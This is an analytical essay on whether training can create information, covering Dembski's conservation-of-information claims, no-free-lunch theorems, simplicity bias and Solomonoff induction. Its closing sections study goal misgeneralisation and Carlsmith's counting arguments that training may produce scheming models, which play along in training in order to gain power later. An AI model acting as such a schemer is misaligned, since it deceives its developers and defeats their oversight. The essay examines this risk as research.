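Dembski and Marks end the 2009 paper with the fairly modest claim that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of novel information. They ask researchers to report both how hard a problem is and how much problem-specific information their program contains, which is a sensible request whatever one thinks of intelligent design. In the podcast interview *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (Intelligent Design the Future, 2026), Dembski applies the same criticism to Avida, a simulation in which digital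 organisms evolved complex logic functions. He says the result was no surprise because the programmers had explicitly rewarded increasingly complex functions.

Dembski's conclusions about nature are much stronger. In the 2026 essay he says that all of Darwinism, insofar as it explains complexity by simplicity, commits an "offloading fallacy" because it moves the improbability elsewhere without reducing it. *Nature's Missing Law of Information* compares conservation of information to the second law of thermodynamics, since both rule things out. In 2006 he argued from the regress of searches that either an intelligence that needs no prior information created the information in the universe, or physical processes are working out information that was always there. *Irreducible Intelligence*, a later episode of Intelligent Design the Future, lists three possible sources, which Dembski calls frontloading,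 brute chance and irreducible intelligence.

Dembski argues less formally about AI. According to Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), he considers artificial general intelligence a myth and AI a tool, not a mind. His evidence is that Tesla's driving system learns from billions of video frames, while people learn to drive from far less. This comparison of efficiency does not follow from the conservation-of-information inequality. A machine that learns less efficiently can still acquire its abilities from more data. By the same reasoning, a person who learns quickly must also have got an advantage from somewhere.

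One can make a stronger case about training in Dembski and Marks's terms without appealing to design in nature. A trained network reliably behaves like a competent assistant, while one with random weights almost never does, so the ratio between the two probabilities is enormous. If the inequality applies, the data, the rewards and the engineers' choices must together account for at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of that ratio.

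### Objections and replies

Tellgren's *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, an early critique of a draft by Dembski and Marks, appeared in 2007 on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory. It points out that the three measures are probabilities that Dembski and Marks have put through a logarithm and renamed "information". That is accurate, though information theory routinely measures events this way. The word becomes misleading when it suggests a substance that somebody must have supplied, because a log-ratio compares two probabilities and contains no term for a source. The 1,024 blind guesses, for example, gained their 10 bits from repetition alone.

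Physical processes can also produce active information. Suppose the inside of a bowl is divided into 2²⁰ equal patches and a ball is released above one of them at random. The ball almost always comes to rest on the lowest patch, which a uniform draw would pick about once in a million times. The process therefore has close to 20 bits of active information, all of it due to gravity and the shape of the bowl.

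The baseline is also a choice. Dembski and Marks justify a uniform baseline by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which says that someone with no prior knowledge must treat all the possibilities as equally probable. *Uniform Distribution is a Model Assumption*, a 2007 reply to Dembski by the mathematician Olle Häggström, objects that a uniform distribution is a claim about how the world produces things and needs evidence like any other claim.

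Dembski and Marks allow that "Other baselines can be used", and their 2010 definition permits any of them, so the amount of information a search needs depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. By their figures, a character of English carries 4.76 bits if all 27 characters are equally likely, and about 4.05 bits if the baseline reflects how common each letter is. For a typical 28-character phrase, the second baseline removes about 20 of the 133 bits of difficulty before any search begins.

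Häggström also objected that real search spaces lack the symmetry that the search theorem needs. If every assignment of fitness to DNA sequences were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's genome would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random string. Felsenstein made a similar argument in a joint critique of the search for a search with Tom English, a computer scientist whose 1999 paper Dembski and Marks cite as one source of the conservation law. They accepted the theorems but disputed what follows from them. They argued that most of the "searches" in Dembski and Marks's collection have nothing to do with organisms that reproduce at different rates. Once such organisms exist, they already do far better than blind search, and ordinary physics tends to give similar genotypes similar fitness.

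Dembski replies that a smooth fitness landscape also needs explaining. In the 2026 interview with Intelligent Design the Future, he discusses Dawkins's picture of evolution as a climb up the gentle side of a mountain. He says that most possible mountains have no gentle side, so one that does is itself highly improbable.

This reply again assumes a uniform draw, this time over mountains instead of strings of DNA. The offloading inequality does not imply that assumption. In the inequality, P(E) is the overall probability of E by every route, including routes through smooth landscapes. If physics makes smooth landscapes common, P(E) is not tiny. In a world with gravity, the ball reaches the bottom of the bowl with a probability close to 1, so the inequality puts no real limit on how probable the cause can be. A contradiction arises only if one sets P(E) to the blind-search figure, 2⁻²⁰ for the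 ball or 10⁻⁴⁰ for the phrase, while F describes a process in a world that does not work by blind search.

The biologist H. Allen Orr objected that evolution has no preset target and so isn't a search. Dembski answers that organisms need certain functions to live, and that biologists can treat these as targets without assuming that anyone intended them. That seems fair, but p still depends on how broadly one defines the target. A blind search is far more likely to find *some* working enzyme than one particular enzyme, and likewise far more likely to find some program that passes a test than one particular program that does.

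The two sides agree that natural selection transfers information from an existing source, but disagree over whether that source needs a designer. Felsenstein describes the 2009 paper's picture as one in which the information is already in the fitness surface and natural selection transfers it into the genotype. In a reply to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, Dembski writes that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". Applied to machine learning, both descriptions imply that gradient descent moves information from the data and rewards into the weights, which few researchers would find surprising.

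"Programmed in" can mean that the programmer supplied the solution itself or only a way to find it. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, an online discussion of Dembski's 2025 monograph, a critic recalls a dispute over a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves solutions by mutation and selection. Sal Cordova, an intelligent design advocate, insisted that the program was only repeating what its programmer had put in, but he failed to find the solution that it found. A programmer can supply a rule for scoring solutions without knowing the best one. Dembski and Marks would count the scoring rule as active information, and under their definition they would be right. But supplying the rule is different from supplying the solution, even if the solution follows from the rule after enough computation.

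### Conserved active information

Active information measures only the change in a search's chance of hitting its target. If a search becomes more likely to hit one item, it must become less likely to hit others, and the measure omits those losses. In *Conserved active information*, Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025) aim to answer what they call a longstanding critique of this omission, though they name no critic.

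They first define the total information of a distribution by adding up −log₂ of every outcome's probability. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, weights each of these terms by the outcome's probability, but total information counts them all equally. Conserved active information is the total after the search gains its knowledge minus the total before. If the only outcomes are "target" and "everything else", this comes to

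log₂[ p(1 − p) / q(1 − q) ]

Chen and Díaz-Pachón prove that there are three regimes for a small target and a uniform baseline. The table shows them for the target with p = 2⁻²⁰.

| Regime | Condition | Example q | Active information | Conserved active information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | q < p | 2⁻²¹ | −1 bit | about +1 bit |
| Mild knowledge | p < q < 1 − p | ½ | +19 bits | about −18 bits |
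| Strong knowledge | q > 1 − p | 1 − 2⁻²¹ | about +20 bits | about +1 bit |

Chen and Díaz-Pachón interpret a negative value as a redistribution of information within the system and a positive value as a sign that new information entered from outside. They conjecture that large language models often work in the mild regime, by redistributing knowledge that people embedded through their choice of training data and architecture. They suggest that true general intelligence might be a machine's ability to enter the strong regime on its own. In another version of the paper, they write that a search problem above the threshold "requires a programmer".

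The theorem does not support these interpretations. Swapping q and 1 − q leaves the formula's value unchanged, so a bug that halves a search's chance of success has the same conserved active information as a nearly perfect search. Under these interpretations, the bug would also need information from outside. It is also odd to look for general intelligence in the strong regime. With a one-in-a-million target, a search that succeeds 999,999 times in a million still has only "mild knowledge", because its failure rate is slightly above 2⁻²⁰.

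The sign also depends on how one groups the outcomes. Chen and Díaz-Pachón prove in a lemma that the quantity is never negative when the baseline is uniform and every item is counted separately. If the search that succeeds half the time spreads its failures evenly over the other items, the same search has conserved active information of about −18 bits with two groups and about +1,048,555 bits with all 2²⁰ items counted separately. In their discussion, Chen and Díaz-Pachón describe the quantity as the active information on the target plus that on everything else, which has the opposite sign from their definition.

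"Conservation" here is an accounting convention. The proof relies on the fact that probabilities add up to 1 and on the conditions under which a logarithm is positive. It doesn't mention training data, a learner or an update rule, so it cannot establish what learning can or cannot produce. One of the paper's own examples is a random walk on a network of points, which makes an initially unlikely target more likely with nobody steering it. The ball in the bowl can reach the strong regime if it gets stuck on the way down less than once in a million releases. One possible reply is that the ball gives off heat, so the system is open to its surroundings, but an open system doesn't need a programmer.

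### From the inequality to "training cannot create X"

Active information is a valid way to express a ratio, and the search-for-a-search bound holds whenever its premise is true. Neither depends on the data processing inequality, a separate theorem about how processing can change Shannon information. Together with the no-free-lunch theorems, they support the modest conclusion that if training reliably produces a trait that a blindly drawn function would almost never have, something about the training process favours that trait.

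The argument fails when it goes on to claim that someone must have put the trait in. The bound concerns training processes drawn from a collection whose average success is p. Engineers do not draw training processes that way, and the physical world that produces their data isn't a uniform draw either. Something can favour a trait without anyone having supplied that trait. It may be a regularity in the data, a side effect of the architecture, or a rule as general as "make changes that lower the loss", which helps with many targets at once. One of Dembski and Marks's own examples of useful knowledge, listening to a lock's tumblers, is general in the same way because it works on more than one lock.

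Even if the premise is granted, it implies only that reaching the target requires a certain amount of information, not that it is impossible. The requirement here is only nineteen bits. At three bits a word, as in the earlier example of pretraining loss, seven words would supply enough information if they were all relevant to the target.

Selecting a goal can take as little as one bit, enough to decide between two equally likely candidates, and the random starting weights can supply that bit by chance. Active information is log₂(q/p) for wanted and unwanted goals alike. The agent that learned to follow its partner instead of visiting the spheres in the right order got its goal from a regularity in its environment that no one had meant to teach. If "inputs" covers the data, the rewards, the architecture and chance, then the claim that the information was in the inputs all along is true of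 every possible outcome of training, so it gives no reason to expect one goal over another.

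## The view that the theorems do not bind because real problems are simple

Wolpert's averaged theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and Dembski and Marks usually measure a search against a blind draw from all the possibilities. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023; conference version 2024), Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson point out that a problem drawn this way is almost always noise, which no method could learn, while the problems people care about are rarely noise. They also argue that neural networks are biased toward the kind of structure these problems share. They accept the theorems but think the results "should play no part" in debates about which inductive biases to use.

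### Most possible data are noise

Kolmogorov complexity gives "noise" an exact meaning. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A million alternating zeros and ones have a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits. No program can compute K for every string, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound.

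Structure is rare among all possible strings. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, and each outputs at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, the fraction that can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string is below 2^(1−k). Fewer than one string in a million has a program that is shorter by at least 21 bits, which is less than three bytes.

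The labels in a dataset also form a string, and a trained classifier can compress them. If the classifier gives the true label probability p, a standard coding method can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The total compressed size is the sum of these bits over all labels, plus the size of the classifier and decoder. Suppose 50,000 images are divided among ten classes. Listing the labels directly takes 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. If the classifier's average loss is half a bit per label, the labels take 25,000 bits, so compression saves space if the classifier and decoder together take less than about 141,000 bits.

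Goldblum and colleagues did this with small networks on tables of data from many fields, and with image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The labels for most of the tables and for both photograph collections could be stored in far less space than a direct listing would take. The chance that uniformly random labels would shrink by even 100 bits is less than 1 in 2⁹⁹, so these labels were not drawn uniformly at random.

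The same reasoning gives their own no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose each of n labels is an independent uniform draw from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss, in bits per label, of at least

log₂C − [K(p) + 2 log₂K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c] / n

where c is a small constant that depends on the language. A classifier with a lower loss would compress the labels, and random labels can almost never be compressed. With ten classes, ten million labels and a classifier that fits into a million bits, the loss is at least 3.22 bits with 99 per cent confidence, ignoring c. Guessing gives 3.32 bits.

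Wolpert's theorem concerns inputs outside the training set, but this bound applies even to labels the classifier trained on. A short classifier cannot fit random labels at all, and a large network can memorise them only if its description is roughly as long as the list of labels.

### The Occam bound

Short functions also have an advantage on new data. If someone picks a function before seeing n independent examples, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). A learner picks its function after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every function at once. To achieve this, we allow a total failure probability of δ and give each function h a share of it equal to P(h) × δ, where P is a prior fixed in advance. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives

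true error ≤ training error + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

Goldblum and colleagues use a prior that halves with every extra bit of program length, so ln(1/P(h)) is at most K(h) × ln 2. (K here counts only programs in a format where no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the priors at or below 1.)

Suppose a function makes errors on 5 per cent of 100,000 training examples and has a 1,000-bit program. With 99 per cent confidence, its true error rate is at most 5 + 5.9 = 10.9 per cent. If its shortest program had 100,000 bits, the bound would be 5 + 59 = 64 per cent, which is nearly useless. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so even a network with more parameters than training examples can have a useful bound if someone can compress it.

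The bound, like the guarantee for finite families, is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because no short function fits random labels. It requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it gives no guarantee about how an agent that has seen only red doors in training will behave in mazes with blue doors.

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason for experts to choose a method by hand for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues use the same formula to argue that this choice can be automatic. Suppose a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. They calculate with 99 per cent confidence that its error on new data will exceed its error on the held-out examples by less than 3.4 percentage points, though their formula gives 2.4. They also combined GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets,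 with ViT-B/16, a larger one that does better on big datasets. A penalty favoured GoogLeNet unless the larger network fitted the data better. The combination did well on small and large datasets without anyone choosing between the networks by hand.

### Tests on networks

A convolutional network, which is designed for images, detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This makes sense for photographs but not for a spreadsheet. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tabular data, such as records used to predict airline delays or clicks on adverts, into images with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks trained on these images still classified new rows well. The Occam bound came close to their test error, so the shortness of the learned functions was almost enough to explain their success.

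Goldblum and colleagues next tested GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, on number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula, in a fixed code. For sequences of 30 tokens, the probability that GPT-3 assigned fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

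GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 networks. They had many randomly initialised copies each generate ten binary symbols. These networks produced sequences such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones, even though most of the 1,024 possible sequences have no short repeating pattern. Trained GPT-2 favoured the simple sequences even more strongly. In a further test with 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source, both the trained and untrained networks' sequences were simpler on average than uniformly random ones.

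The GPT-2 test defined simplicity narrowly, as the length of the repeating block, so a network that merely tends to repeat itself would pass. Both models are also several generations old, and we can't infer from these results how strong the preference is in current models, which developers also train heavily by reinforcement learning.

### Solomonoff induction

Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why we should expect it to be low. The past success of simple functions doesn't justify that expectation, because the counting result for past problems leaves the next problem completely open. They look for a better answer in Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

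Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence using a universal computer, one that can run any program, with its program chosen by random coin flips. Let M(x) be the probability that the computer's output begins with the sequence x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs contribute most to M(x). To predict the bit after x, Solomonoff induction compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1).

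In effect, M is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs. If a predictor ν has a program of ℓ bits, then

M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) × ν(x)

Taking logarithms shows that M's total loss on x is at most ℓ bits more than ν's. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a million-bit sequence perfectly, M loses at most 1,000 bits over the whole sequence, whereas giving each bit even odds loses a million. The bound holds for every sequence and doesn't assume that the data come from a probability distribution.

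But no computer can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever without producing output and no general procedure can identify all of them. The guarantee is also weak when M is compared with specialized predictors. A predictor that relies on a large body of background knowledge may need a program of billions of bits, and M could then lose billions of bits more than that predictor does.

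### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues deal with specialists by giving M the same background knowledge. In their example, one can send *Hamlet* as its full text, as a compressed file, as a one-line command that downloads it, or as the words "Text of Hamlet" to someone who knows it by heart. The length needed depends on what the recipient already has. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner has access to, and represent it as a string q that the computer can consult. M^q(x) is then the probability that a random program with access to q produces output beginning with x.

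Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p:

loss of M^q on x − loss of rival on x ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant

I^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x when q is already available. More exactly, it is log₂(1/M^q(x)) minus the same quantity for a computer with access to both p and q. The constant depends only on the choice of computer.

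Suppose a rival's total loss in predicting next year's share prices is 5,000 bits lower than M^q's. Then, apart from the constant, its code must contain at least 5,000 bits of information about those prices that q lacks. Lengthening the code with random digits unrelated to the prices doesn't lower its loss.

This resembles the conservation-of-information claim, since an advantage has to come from information. But the comparison is with a learner that makes full use of everything available to it, and the theorem doesn't assume a uniform draw. It also doesn't guarantee that M^q will predict well. If the data are coin tosses, M^q does no better than chance, and neither does any rival that doesn't already contain the results.

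Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that, in wide networks, disproportionately many weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. Jacot (2026) links one measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but it isn't yet clear whether training keeps that measure small.

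Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) used data generated by random programs with a time limit, and Cowsik and colleagues (2026) extended the method by letting the generator of those programs evolve alongside the network. These networks generalise well to new sequences. But as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the training data can't fully explain this, because a network could fit all of the data and still give any output on unseen inputs. The networks must have had a suitable bias before training, and what that bias is remains an open question.

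### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the programming language. If a language has a one-symbol command for the cubic from the modulo-19 example, the cubic is simpler than the straight line in that language. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives likely objects short descriptions, so every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. If any language is allowed, the claim that real data are simple rules nothing out.

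The usual reply is the invariance theorem. One can write an interpreter for language B in language A, so K measured in A exceeds K measured in B by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object. For a fixed pair of languages, the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that if the sequence is fixed first, one can then choose languages that make the difference in its complexity as large as one likes.

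Sterkenburg's second objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a language, is that no computable method is universal. Hilary Putnam gave the original argument in 1963. In a simple version, we start with any computable predictor and build a sequence one bit at a time, always adding the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if they are tied. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. Yet a short program, barely longer than the predictor's own, generates the sequence, and another predictor that contains this program loses nothing. So for every computable learner, there are simple sequences it never learns.

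An approximation to Solomonoff induction must therefore lack the universality that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any actual method counts as an approximation to it under a suitable choice of universal computer and computing limits, so we learn nothing about deep learning by saying that it approximates Solomonoff induction. He thinks the theory's practical advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether so much math was needed to reach it.

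Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights favour functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to treat that algorithm as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. In his view, the researchers found one particular bias, and the kinds of data it suits still need to be worked out.

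Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute simplicity, but reply that the vantage point determines which language to use. If a learner has a better language available, that language is in q and the learner can call on it with a short command. The learner is therefore biased towards whatever it can easily reach, and no realistic competitor can do much better without extra information. This answers the worry about having picked the wrong language, but not Putnam's argument, because the guarantee is still for M^q, which no computer can run. It is also unclear what q contains for a neural network. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a trained one.

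The compression experiments' finding that real labels aren't uniform draws holds despite the objection, because in any language chosen before looking at the data, uniformly random labels almost never compress. The objection matters more for explaining why networks suit those labels, which requires a description of the networks' bias that doesn't simply restate their success.

Which of two goals is simpler can depend on the language used to describe them. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" both have short descriptions that may differ by only a few bits, and a change of language can easily reverse a difference that small. The features a network has already learned serve as its language, so one would have to examine them to know which goal is simpler for that network.

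### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In their exchange of December 2025, reported by The Decoder, Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". LeCun had said that human intelligence only seems general, and gave chess as an example. He says people play it badly because they lack the memory to search through enough sequences of moves. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all.

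Chess is a poor illustration of the no-free-lunch theorems. The rules determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules needs only enough computing power to find it, and the theorems do not account for computing power.

Hassabis's argument is also incomplete. He calls brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, but being able to compute a function doesn't guarantee being able to learn it from examples. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about theorems showing that neural networks can approximate almost any function. Histograms can do that too, and nobody thinks this makes them good general learners. Taken literally, Hassabis's claim that such systems could learn anything computable conflicts with Putnam's argument that for every computable learner, there is a computable sequence it fails to learn.

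But that sequence is designed to defeat one particular learner, and a system can fail on it and still be general in any ordinary sense. The specialisation that Hassabis concedes need not be narrow either. If Goldblum and colleagues are right, text, images and tables share enough structure for one system to specialise in all of them. Hassabis's remaining disagreement with LeCun is largely about how wide a range of abilities deserves the word "general".

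Shared structure also has limits. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do a bounded amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many algorithms that have short descriptions and would generalise well.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long it takes to find a short program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that for human behaviour the search would take impossibly long. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She must find a program, below some maximum size, that picks a humanly possible behaviour slightly more often than chance. Her search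 only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

Their proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of n bits labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either some small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody has found a way to solve efficiently.

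If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, we could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, we could conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist if Hirahara's problem is intractable.

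van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. If a system seems very human-like, they say, its testers haven't been critical enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' argument. They introduce the problem with examples drawn from human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore rules out a method that works on all such distributions, while Dr Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, needs only a method that works on human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles.

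He also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that networks can learn. The proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so one could substitute the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection and conclude that no network can learn to classify them, which networks have done since 2012. The argument would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed level.

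According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak. It still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce, and distributions in which a cryptographic hash function, designed to be practically impossible to reverse, generates the behaviour.

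Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use pen and paper, the written steps could be part of the training data and make learning easier. He grants that no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, but says this isn't an interesting limit on AI. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

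The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, dismisses the proof as a counting argument. Gyges takes van Rooij and colleagues to reason that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, too many for any system to learn. The formal proof doesn't depend on such a count, because it works by turning one problem into another. But Gyges also makes Guerzhoy's basic criticism, that the argument doesn't account for the structure of behaviour, and gives the counterexample of phone autocorrect, which predicts what people type far better than chance.

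The proof does expose a weakness in the appeal to simplicity. In Perfect-vs-Chance, if a small program predicts every label, a large enough set of labels is highly compressible. By the Occam bound, anyone who found that program could expect it to work on new examples, so the only difficulty is finding it. Low Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not enough to make a problem learnable in practice. The data must also have structure that gradient descent can find in a reasonable time.

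Much human behaviour evidently has such structure. For example, when the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word, language models predict that word far better than chance, even in unseen passages thousands of words long. van Rooij and colleagues could answer that no single system can refute their theorem, because it concerns how the required resources grow as situations become more complex. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't imply that real systems must fail at any particular level of complexity.

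## The view that training data leave the learned goal open

A bias toward simple functions can explain why a network does well on problems it has not seen, but the developers in the maze example cannot use it to determine whether their agent is pursuing doors or red things. Both goals also earn full reward in new mazes if the doors are red, so testing the agent on any number of such held-out mazes would not show which goal it learned.

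In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI whose owner has trained it to paint a barn red. The AI may have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours, or some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but each could lead to different behaviour in other situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who mostly ignore the chance to have hundreds of children through sperm and egg banks. Small experiments have also produced unintended goals. In one described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent trained to collect a coin learned to go to the coin's usual place instead.

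Developers can respond by varying the training. Adding a few mazes with blue doors would select against an agent that wants red things. But more variety may not select against an agent that wants something else entirely and understands that it is in training. Such an agent has a reason to reach doors of every colour until training ends.

### Possible minds and probable minds

Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) considers every mind that one could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are about two to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should avoid saying either that all minds do something or that none do. The size of the space is a fair reason to believe this claim about what is possible,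 but the claim doesn't imply anything about which of these minds a company is likely to build.

Yudkowsky's later statements are about probability. Gyges quotes a 2013 post in which he says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges also quotes his 2025 book with Soares, which says that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The size of the space of possible preferences supports the second statement only if training resembles a random draw from that space. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from a comparison with evolution, but one case of selection producing unintended drives doesn't show how often that happens. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that they present no theory that data could test.

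### Carlsmith's two arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimates about a 25 per cent chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that isn't a schemer scores well only if its goal is the coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. Any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain power later. More goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than without it.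 This is the "strict counting argument" that, other things equal, training will probably select a schemer.

The strict argument allows for selection by counting only the goals that already earn high reward, so it is more careful than simply noting that most goals are bad. Carlsmith compares the cruder argument to saying that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts don't form one. Both arguments neglect how strongly engineers, or gradient descent, select among the possibilities.

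Carlsmith explains the strict argument but doesn't rely on it. He says its most natural reading assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to select any individual model that scores well. He sees no good reason to assume this, since gradient descent might favour one whole class of models over another. He compares the problem to guessing what Bob ate without knowing his taste in food. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 5/6 if each restaurant is equally likely, but 1/3 if each cuisine is equally likely.

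The argument that persuades Carlsmith is what he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is unprincipled. The argument still depends loosely on the number of goals that lead to scheming. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model plays along in training because it wants its developers to get raises, since that requires one odd goal in particular.

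Both arguments assume that a wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges an inference often used to support this assumption, from "power would help with many goals" to "agents with those goals will pursue power". Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, a model that wants paperclips and also cares about honesty might not scheme, so considering each goal alone overstates how many models would scheme. This weakens the count but doesn't remove the uncertainty, because we also don't know whether training would give a model these other values.

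Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and reports that it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model doesn't interpret instructions so literally as to cause disaster, but poor evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would refuse too.

### Why the odds do not move

Bayes' theorem makes this last point exact. Let A and B be two goals, and let D be the behaviour that training rewards. Then

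P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)]

The left side is the odds between the goals after training. On the right, the first factor is the odds before training, and the second compares how well the two goals predict the rewarded behaviour. If they predict it equally well, the second factor is 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged.

For example, if "reach a door" starts out three times as probable as "reach something red", it is still three times as probable after a million mazes with red doors, because both goals lead to the same behaviour there. Suppose the next maze has a blue door and a red box. An agent that wants doors earns the reward 90 per cent of the time, and an agent that wants red things earns it 10 per cent of the time. The rewarded behaviour is then nine times as likely under the first goal, so the odds in its favour rise from 3:1 to 27:1.

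The same formula shows when a count of goals matters. The total prior of a group of goals is the number of goals in the group multiplied by their average prior. If all the goals in two groups fit the training behaviour equally well, then

odds of group 1 to group 2 = (N₁ / N₂) × (average prior in group 1 / average prior in group 2)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of goals. The strict counting argument uses the first factor and assumes that the second is about 1.

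Suppose that 2²⁰ goals (about a million) lead to scheming and one does not, and that a goal's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. If each scheming goal takes 10 more bits to describe than the other goal, the odds are 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of scheming. If each takes 30 more bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against scheming, even though the number of scheming goals is the same.

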